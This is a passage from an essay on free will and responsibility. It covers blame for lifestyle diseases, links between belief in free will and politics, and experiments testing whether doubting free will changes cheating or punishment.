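Health services face the same question when patients' habits have helped make them ill. In a 2011 Danish survey, 46.5% of respondents said that obese people should pay for their own weight-loss surgery, and 20.3% didn't know. Of those who wanted patients to pay, 74.5% said they would change their minds if there was evidence that the patient wasn't responsible for being obese. So only about 12% of all respondents would have made patients pay regardless.

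*Are we responsible for our lifestyle diseases?*, which describes the survey, argues that such evidence should make no difference. If causes remove responsibility, nobody is ever responsible, so discovering another cause changes nothing. If they don't, as compatibilists believe, the discovery is irrelevant. The second half is mistaken, because compatibilists do care whether a cause damages someone's ability to respond to reasons. Evidence that a disorder made a patient's hunger almost irresistible would matter to them, but evidence of a gene for liking cake might not.

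Even if smokers freely choose to smoke, it doesn't follow that those who fall ill should pay for their treatment. Imagine 100 people who smoke equally heavily, of whom 10 need treatment that costs £50,000 each. If the hospital charges those 10, they pay for their bad luck as well as their smoking, while the other 90 pay nothing for the same choice. A tobacco tax that took £5,000 from each smoker would raise the same £500,000. A luck egalitarian who thinks ordinary choice is enough for responsibility should prefer the tax. One who thinks responsibility requires ultimate control has no reason based on responsibility to charge smokers, but might still support the tax if it persuaded people to quit.

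Levy (2018), in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, thinks governments should avoid blaming patients. The stakes are high, since changes in lifestyle could prevent up to 40% of premature deaths. Levy accepts that many people meet the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. They know they eat too much, and they might stop eating chocolate if its price quadrupled. His argument runs roughly as follows:

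1. We can't be very confident that anyone is morally responsible, as Levy also argued in the case of punishment.
2. Holding people responsible for their own ill health reduces support for policies that would prevent illness.
3. So wrongly blaming people for their ill health probably costs more than wrongly excusing them.
4. We should therefore act as if they are not responsible.

For the second step, Levy relies mainly on an American study of attitudes to childhood obesity by Wolfson and colleagues (2015). People who held parents more responsible than schools, governments and companies were less likely to support a tax on sugary food or a ban on advertising unhealthy food during children's programmes, but they did support compulsory exercise in schools. Levy suggests that people oppose measures that seem to punish someone they don't blame. He thinks they wrongly treat responsibility as a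 fixed amount, so that more blame for parents leaves less for companies. But two assassins who each fire a shot that would have killed the mayor are both fully responsible for the death. Levy adds that tobacco and food companies have appealed to personal responsibility to resist regulation.

The study shows a correlation, and the cause may run the other way. People who already dislike taxes and bans may blame parents because this gives them a reason to oppose such measures. How much the policies would achieve is also uncertain. Levy calls the results of sugar-tax trials equivocal. But he points out that obesity has spread far too fast for genetic change to explain, so changing people's surroundings could probably reverse some of it.

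Levy acknowledges that holding people responsible might help them become better at looking after themselves, as McGeer and Vargas would expect. This would count in favour of blame under Alexander's rule for when to condemn, and against Levy's third step. A deflationist could also still believe that patients are responsible and support the sugar tax, by persuading voters that companies can be responsible too. Still, Levy seems right that a government can decide whether to tax sugar without first deciding whom to blame for obesity. His argument depends less on his doubts about free will than on the evidence of what the policies achieve.

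### Belief in free will and political outlook

Psychologists have found that conservatives tend to believe more strongly in free will, at least in North America. For *Belief in free will is associated with a conservative worldview* (2012), Jasmine Carey and Delroy Paulhus surveyed 222 students, 253 people from the wider community and another 161 students online. People who believed more strongly in free will tended to be more religious, have more authoritarian attitudes and believe more strongly that the world is just. In the third group, they also tended to be more supportive of retributive punishment. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports a similar link between belief in free will and harsher attitudes to everyday wrongdoing.

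Religion may explain part of the political pattern. Carey's *Development and validation of a measure of free will belief* found that, among 222 students, belief in free will was no longer linked to conservatism or authoritarianism after controlling for religiosity. But the Center for Mind and Culture's *Belief in free will correlates with conservatism* reports that in the third of the later studies, belief in free will was still associated with valuing loyalty, authority and purity after a similar adjustment.

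Determinists are not necessarily liberals either. Carey found that belief in free will and belief in determinism were unrelated. In *Escape from Freedom* (2020), Thomas Costello, Shauna Bowes and Scott Lilienfeld studied three community samples, one of up to 20,010 people and the others of 500 and 419. They report "moderate to large" correlations between authoritarianism and belief in determinism. The researchers measured belief in two kinds of determinism, as Dolan explains in *New study finds authoritarian personality traits are associated with belief in determinism* (2020). People who believed in fate tended to be more socially conservative and more comfortable with inequality between groups. People who believed that genes determine our lives were also more comfortable with this inequality but not especially conservative. Costello suggests that authoritarianism and determinism may both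 appeal to people who want certainty.

Believing in free will may also lead people to think that the poor can escape poverty. Vonasch and Baumeister (2013), in *Implications of free will beliefs for basic theory and societal benefit*, report that people who believed more strongly in free will had more empathy for the working poor and wanted more socio-economic equality. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the belief simply makes people blame the poor. The result may depend on whether people take free will to mean that the poor have already had their chance or that they could do better if given one.

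In *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization*, Everett, Clark and colleagues (2020) suggest that moral judgements come before belief in free will. They combined five studies with 308,499 participants and found that conservatives were quicker than liberals to see things as morally bad, even when the subject wasn't political. In a separate analysis of 14,707 people, conservatives believed more in free will, and their stronger wish to hold wrongdoers responsible statistically accounted for the difference. Even a small difference can be statistically reliable in samples this large, so their size doesn't show that the political gap is wide.

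Everett and colleagues then varied the wrongdoing. When liberals and conservatives condemned an act equally, such as spreading malicious rumours about a colleague, they attributed equal free will to the person who did it. The Psychologist's *We tend to see acts we disapprove of as deliberate* (2020) describes another story, in which a father complains to a school because his child's teacher is transgender. Liberals condemned acts like this more than conservatives did, and attributed more free will to the people who did them. That reversal was weak and became statistically significant only after the researchers recruited more participants. But if the general pattern is right, explaining free will away may do little to change anyone's politics, since people would partly be fitting their view of free will to judgements they had already made.

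Drawing attention to choice seems to affect political attitudes, at least briefly. *The Unanticipated Interpersonal and Societal Consequences of Choice* (Savani, Stephens and Markus, 2011) reports five studies. In some, participants watched a video of a man doing ordinary things and pressed a key either when he made a choice or when he touched an object. Americans who had been thinking about choice became less supportive of affirmative action and of measures to reduce pollution, and more supportive of legalising drugs. They also blamed victims more and felt less empathy for disadvantaged people. In India, thinking about choice didn't reduce empathy.

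More recently, Wang and Savani (2022), in *The salience of choice reduces social responsibility*, combined laboratory experiments with data on how far people obeyed stay-at-home orders during the Covid-19 pandemic. They concluded that thinking about choice makes people act more in their own interest. These results should worry deflationists a little, because telling the public that ordinary choice is real and important may encourage people to think in terms of choice. But none of these experiments tested a deflationary account, and someone can notice choices everywhere without having any view about what makes a choice free.

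### Whether deflation favours a side

A deflationary account weakens some political arguments. It makes a large fortune harder to defend on the grounds that its owner is entirely self-made, if nobody could be self-made in that sense. It also makes it harder to argue that people can't be responsible for their poverty if their decisions had causes. The first argument is more common on the right and the second on the left, but neither side depends on them.

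The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek agreed with Rawls and Nozick that markets don't give people what they deserve, as a commenter on the blog post *Rawls against desert* (2004) points out. Hayek defended markets mainly because prices help people use knowledge that no planner could collect. Neither his argument nor Anderson's argument that citizens should be able to live as equals depends on what is true about free will.

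Free-will scepticism is a bigger problem for people who defend inequality by appeal to desert, since it would remove their main reason for accepting any of the gap. Many voters probably think about pay and welfare in this way, so a public that came to accept scepticism might become more willing to redistribute income, or it might keep its views and change only its reasons for them. A follower of Nozick, a luck egalitarian who accepts ordinary choice and a follower of Rawls could all agree with Yudkowsky about how Priya decided to work late, and still disagree about how much of her pay should go to Tom.

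## What experiments show about belief in free will

Losing belief in free will could change whether people steal when no one is watching, or how they decide as jurors, even if it doesn't change how they vote on pay and welfare. Smilansky fears that people would excuse their own bad behaviour, while Greene and Cohen hoped that they would punish others less. Since 2008 psychologists have tested both predictions, usually by giving some people a short text against free will and others a neutral text, then comparing what they do next. Several small early experiments supported the predictions, but most of the larger ones that followed did not.

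### Two experiments on cheating

*The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) first reports an experiment with 30 students. Some read a passage in which the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick says that most scientists now consider free will an illusion. The others read a passage by Crick about consciousness. All of them then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that, because of a fault, each answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to work honestly. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others about 10 times.

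In this task a student could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. In the second experiment, with 119 students, cheating required action. Some students spent 15 minutes thinking about statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers", while others read statements supporting free will or neutral facts about things like sugar cane. They then answered 15 test questions for a dollar per correct answer. The experimenter pretended to have a meeting and left them to mark their own answers, shred them and take their pay from an envelope of coins. Vohs and Schooler found that students who had read the determinist statements took more money than those who had read the other statements. They also ended up with more than students who had read the same determinist statements but whose answers the experimenter marked, so the statements had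 not simply improved their scores.

Because the students shredded their answers, the experimenters knew only how much each group of two to five people had taken. One or two people could have taken most of the extra money. The published analysis also seems to have treated each student's pay as a separate measurement. In a corrected version, Vohs and Schooler report that the overall difference between the five conditions narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068, originally published as below 0.01). The difference between the determinist group and everyone else is still significant (p = 0.01).

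### Larger repeats

*Many Labs 5* repeated the first experiment with 621 people. An earlier attempt had found no effect on cheating, and one possible reason was that people had found Crick's passage hard to understand. So some participants used materials close to the original ones, while others got an easier text and a better questionnaire about free will. The changes made no difference. Across both versions, people who read the text against free will cheated more by only 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. The difference in the original experiment was 0.88 standard deviations, by the calculation of Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020), in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*

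The texts in *Many Labs 5* didn't weaken people's belief in free will either. The result is therefore good evidence that reading a few pages of Crick doesn't reliably make people cheat, but it can't show what would happen if people really stopped believing in free will. *Many Labs 5* did check whether participants with weaker beliefs cheated more, and found that they did not.

Nadelhoffer and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of losing the belief. In two of their five studies, with 283 and 268 people, Crick's passage changed neither belief nor cheating. For their last study they recruited 982 people online and used the statements from the second original experiment. This time belief in free will fell, but cheating didn't rise. After the reading, participants took a 15-question test on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, knowing that the ten highest scorers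 would each get a $10 bonus. Those who had read the statements against free will reported 9.88 correct answers on average, and the others reported 10.11.

But belief fell by only about 0.15 standard deviations on the main questionnaire. In Vohs and Schooler's first experiment, belief and cheating had a correlation of −0.53. If belief influenced cheating that strongly, a drop of 0.15 should increase cheating by only about 0.08 standard deviations (0.15 × 0.53), which a study with 491 people in each group would usually miss. The study is therefore strong evidence against a large effect of reading such statements, but weaker evidence against an effect of giving up the belief altogether.

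### Pooling 145 experiments

A 2022 meta-analysis combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in which researchers tried to change people's belief in free will or determinism. The table gives its main results in standard deviations. A positive number means people who read or watched material against free will scored higher than the comparison group.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
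|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

The materials slightly change what people say they believe. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen the material against free will would report the weaker belief in it about 58% of the time.

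The figure for antisocial behaviour probably exaggerates the effect, so it supports Smilansky less than it appears to. A small experiment gives a noisy result, so it reaches statistical significance only if the measured difference happens to be large. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the small experiments in journals will tend to show large effects even when the true effect is tiny or absent. In the pooled data, smaller experiments did find larger effects, and the average effect was 0.50 in published experiments but 0.15 in unpublished ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Two standard methods of correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to zero.

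Those methods can miss real effects, especially when there are few studies. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't rule out a small influence on behaviour, but it gives no good reason to believe in one.

Some experiments found effects in the other direction. Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, let participants earn a little money by giving another participant an electric shock. Those who had read a text saying that people are just neurons guided by their biology gave fewer shocks. Perhaps the text made them less vindictive, as Pereboom would hope. But this is also a single striking result, so readers who distrust such results about cheating have the same reason to distrust this one.

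### Are believers better people?

*Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* reports four studies that found no positive link between believing in free will and behaving well. People who have always doubted free will could still have behaved worse than believers, even if reading a short text can't change whether someone believes in it.

Genschow (2023), in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, did find a link between belief in free will and helping, across five studies and 1,467 people. In the first study, 355 people rated how likely they would be to help in ten situations, such as when a homeless person asks for money. Their willingness to help had a correlation of only 0.13 with belief in free will, compared with 0.26 for belief in dualism, the idea that people have a soul or mind that is more than their brain. Once Genschow controlled for belief in dualism, belief in free will no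 longer predicted willingness to help in that study.

The later studies are harder to interpret. In the fifth, belief in determinism had a correlation of 0.61 with stated willingness to help, the opposite of what someone worried about determinism would expect. But people in that study who agreed with statements supporting free will also tended to agree with those supporting determinism, so some may have agreed with whatever they read. People may also say they would help when they wouldn't. Still, these results suggest that a moral difference between people who believe in free will and people who doubt it might have more to do with religion or belief in a soul than with free will.

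### Whether the change in belief lasts

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) followed people for longer in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs ... over time?* In their first two experiments, participants who had read a text against free will reported weaker belief in free will on the same day and the next day. In the second experiment, the difference remained a week later.

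The text may not have persuaded the participants. Someone who reads an article against free will and later gets a questionnaire about free will from the same researchers can guess what they expect and may answer accordingly. In the third experiment, the researchers kept participants from connecting the later questionnaire with the text, and the lasting effect disappeared.

This also makes the earlier results harder to interpret. In many of the experiments, the questionnaire came straight after the text, so part of the average change of 0.29 standard deviations may reflect people going along with what they had just read. If so, most of these experiments had no group that had stopped believing in free will.

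### Shorter sentences for a reformed killer

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, tested the prediction Greene and Cohen had made ten years earlier. They first surveyed 244 Americans. Those who believed more strongly in free will gave more weight to retribution as a reason for punishing criminals, but no more weight to the good effects of punishment.

The team then asked 46 students to sentence a man who had beaten someone to death. In the story, he would first undergo a treatment that almost always prevents reoffending, and keeping him in prison afterwards would not deter anyone else. Like Frank, the paralysed burglar, he would pose little or no risk, so the main reason left for a long sentence was that he deserved it. Students who had read Crick's passage against free will chose about five years on average, while the others chose about ten.

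Another 88 students read popular science articles before sentencing the same man. Some read about brain scans that seemed to separate people's movements from their conscious intentions, in articles that never mentioned free will. They chose shorter sentences than students who had read about nuclear power and headaches, and blamed the man less, with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 compared with 6.0. The team also reports that taking a university neuroscience course reduced students' support for retribution.

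These experiments address the right question, because they separate retribution from protection and deterrence. But they are about as small as the original studies of cheating, and one of them used the same passage by Crick. Across the nine experiments on punishment in the meta-analysis, the average reduction was 0.15 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the finding that doubting free will makes people cheat while relying on the finding that it makes them merciful.

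### Professional judges

Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues, in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, recruited 87 professional judges in Germany, who, unlike students, sentence people as part of their job. After reading one of two passages by Crick, the judges recommended prison sentences for ten crimes, such as a contract killing and a fatal stabbing. Those who had read the passage against free will expressed less belief in it than the other judges did. They recommended 110 months on average, compared with 115 for the others.

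The researchers take this as a sign that promoting scepticism about free will would have little effect on sentencing. They suggest that training and published precedents keep judges' decisions steady. But the sentences varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a one-year reduction, and the researchers' own analysis only weakly supports the conclusion that there was no effect. The judges also averaged less than three years' experience in criminal law, compared with 16 in private law.

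The judges also reported how much they had thought about retribution and deterrence. Those who had read the passage against free will reported thinking more about retribution than about deterrence, while the other judges showed no clear difference. This result was exploratory and may be a fluke, but it is awkward for Greene and Cohen, because a text meant to undermine retribution should have had the opposite effect.

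### General belief and a particular wrongdoer

In *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) think results like these occur because people judging a thief ask whether that thief could choose, and hardly consider whether free will exists.

In the first study, more than 1,000 people read and rewrote 15 statements that were either against free will or neutral. The statements against free will reduced agreement with "I have free will" from 83 to 67 on a 100-point scale. Some participants then had the chance to steal up to a dollar from a stranger. Others learned that someone had stolen 80 cents, and either rated how much they blamed the thief or decided how much of the thief's pay to take away. People who had read the statements against free will stole no more than those who had read the neutral ones, and blamed and punished the thief no less.

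In the second study, researchers approached 275 people at a public beach in Rhode Island. Some read one of six short challenges to free will, based on ideas such as genes and environment, destiny, or a computer that can predict the future. None of the challenges changed how people judged a wrongdoer. Whatever they had read, 92% of participants were certain that the wrongdoer had the capacity to choose, and 78% were certain that the wrongdoer had free will.

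The third study compared the two kinds of belief directly. Students watched a video in which a woman ended up with $10 of her partner's money in a game. In one version she chose how much to steal, and in the other a die roll determined the amount. Students blamed and punished her much more when she chose. Reading statements against free will again made no clear difference to either judgement. The comparison is a little unfair, because she did hardly anything wrong in the version with the die.

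The fourth study avoids that problem, since the person in every story committed an assault. The stories differed in how much something had impaired the person's free will. The 282 participants blamed the person less when the impairment was worse, and most of this effect seemed to occur because they thought the person was less able to choose.

This resembles Morse's account of courts, which ask whether a defendant was rational and whether anyone compelled him. It may also explain why the shop owner might accept everything in Crick's passage and stay just as angry with the assistant. The passage is about everybody, so it gives the owner no reason to think the assistant was less able than other people to leave the money alone. A sceptic can reply that people ought to apply the general argument to the assistant, but the experiments suggest they don't do so unprompted.

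### Believers punish more

Surveys, unlike the experiments, show a fairly consistent link between belief in free will and punishment. *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries* draws on answers from 8,917 people. Those who believed more strongly in free will wanted harsher responses to everyday wrongdoing. Countries with stronger average belief also had more support for the death penalty and more people in prison.

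*Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* compares 115 people in Britain, 98 in Norway and 115 in Sweden. The British participants believed more strongly in libertarian free will and in a soul separate from the body than the Norwegians and Swedes did, and they chose harsher punishments for an imaginary crime. Across all 328 people, those who believed more strongly in free will tended to choose harsher sentences.

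The countries differ in many ways besides belief in free will, so comparing them doesn't show that weakening the belief would reduce imprisonment. Norway and Sweden have justice systems that emphasise rehabilitation, and growing up with such a system might make people less punitive and also lead them to think of crime as something with causes. A comparison between 44 countries has the same problem, since religion or the crime rate could affect both what people believe and how many people a country imprisons.

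Wanting to punish someone may also lead people to believe in free will. Suppose the owner is furious and wants the assistant in prison. If somebody mentions the assistant's childhood, the owner may insist that the assistant chose freely, because admitting otherwise would make the anger harder to justify. In 2014 Cory Clark and colleagues argued that the desire to hold wrongdoers responsible generally strengthens people's belief in free will. If they are right, surveys would show that believers are more punitive even if changing the belief had no effect on punishment.

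Monroe and Ysidron (2019) set out to repeat Clark's experiments and test a different explanation. They propose that observers see free will in any unusual act, whether it is good, bad or merely strange. Someone who gives a stranger his coat, or walks to work backwards, seems to have made a choice in a way that someone catching the usual bus does not. On this view, observers see free will in a theft partly because most people don't steal, and they would see it even without a wish to punish the thief.

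Other evidence on Clark's idea is mixed. The results of Everett and colleagues fit it, but those of the preprint *People Are Not Sure What Free Will Is* do not, because participants saw less free will in immoral acts than in neutral ones. So it is unclear how much of the link in the surveys comes from anger. Either way, the surveys can't make up for the weak experimental evidence that lowering belief in free will reduces punishment.

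### What the texts actually say

None of these experiments tested what happens when somebody accepts a deflationary account. Crick's passage says that free will is an illusion. Wisniewski, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Relating free will beliefs and attitudes*, describe it as also making a more radical claim, that our conscious choices and reasons are only explanations we make up after unconscious brain activity has determined what we do. The passage also compares believing in free will to believing that the Earth is flat.

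Ayer and Yudkowsky would reject most of this. On Yudkowsky's account, the assistant's weighing of his options helped cause the theft. A reader of Crick's passage could reasonably conclude that there is no point in thinking hard about temptation, while someone who has understood Yudkowsky should conclude that thinking about it can change what they do.

The shorter statements have a similar problem. According to one of the statements Vohs and Schooler used against free will, believing in it contradicts "the known fact that the universe is governed by lawful principles". A compatibilist would deny the contradiction. A deflationist would also be uneasy with one of the statements on the other side, which describes a person as "able to override the genetic and environmental factors" that influence behaviour. This treats the person as separate from those factors, which is the picture Yudkowsky tries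 to remove.

Even sceptics like Pereboom and Caruso don't hold the view in Crick's passage. They deny basic desert but accept that people deliberate and respond to reasons. The meta-analysis also found that the usual experimental materials slightly increase belief in fate, and reduce belief in a separate soul about as much as they reduce belief in free will. If such a text did make people behave worse, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible.

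*Forget the Folk* reports the nearest thing to a test of a deflationary text. In one of its studies, 370 students each read one of two descriptions of free will, presented as scientific findings. In the libertarian description, genes, brain chemistry and social environment can't completely predict what people do. In the compatibilist one, they can, but people still act on their own thoughts and desires, which are links in the chain of causes. The researchers then asked whether, if the scientists were right, a person could have behaved differently. For some students, that person was a man who had committed murder.

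That design could show how people understand a compatibilist description and whether thinking about a murder changes their answer, but it doesn't show whether the description makes them cheat more or punish less. None of the other experiments described above compares a text that denies free will with one that explains it in ordinary terms. Monroe's beach study came close in one respect, because its short claims never mentioned free will and one simply described determinism. But only about 34 people read each claim, and the claims didn't explain how a determined person can still choose.

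A proper test would need at least three groups, each reading either a denial of free will, a deflationary account or something neutral. Wisniewski and colleagues calculated that they needed 528 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so three groups would require nearly 1,600. If the effect on behaviour were half that size, the experiment would need about four times as many people.

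### What illusionists and reformers can take from this

Smilansky no longer has solid experimental evidence that hearing arguments against free will makes people dishonest. This weakens the case for keeping quiet about such arguments, at least when people meet them in an article or a lecture. But he worries less about short-term effects than about a society in which people grow up knowing that they will have an excuse for whatever they do, and no experiment has created anything like that. The Calvinists he discusses, who officially denied free will for generations and remained strict, are probably more relevant to that fear than students who have just read a few pages by Crick.

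The 2026 experiments might reassure him in another way. If reading one text doesn't change people's belief in free will once they stop thinking about the experiment, the belief is robust and needs little protection. Illusionism would also matter less, since there would be less reason to hide an argument that hardly anybody absorbs.

Reformers have a similar difficulty. Greene and Cohen expected neuroscience to weaken support for retribution over many years, and the effect of a single reading can't refute that prediction. But reformers can't safely plan a change in sentencing around it. If Monroe and colleagues are right, a lawyer who wants a shorter sentence for the assistant should explain how gambling affected his ability to choose, and not argue for determinism. Reformers who want milder punishment for everyone may do better to argue about what prison achieves, because that argument doesn't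 require anyone to change their mind about free will first.

Deflationists have to make an educated guess about how their view would affect people. If telling people bluntly that free will is an illusion barely affects how they behave, telling them that ordinary choice is real and has causes seems unlikely to make them cheat. It also seems unlikely to make them more merciful, because they could still judge that the thief could have chosen to leave the money alone, and that judgement seems to matter most to them.
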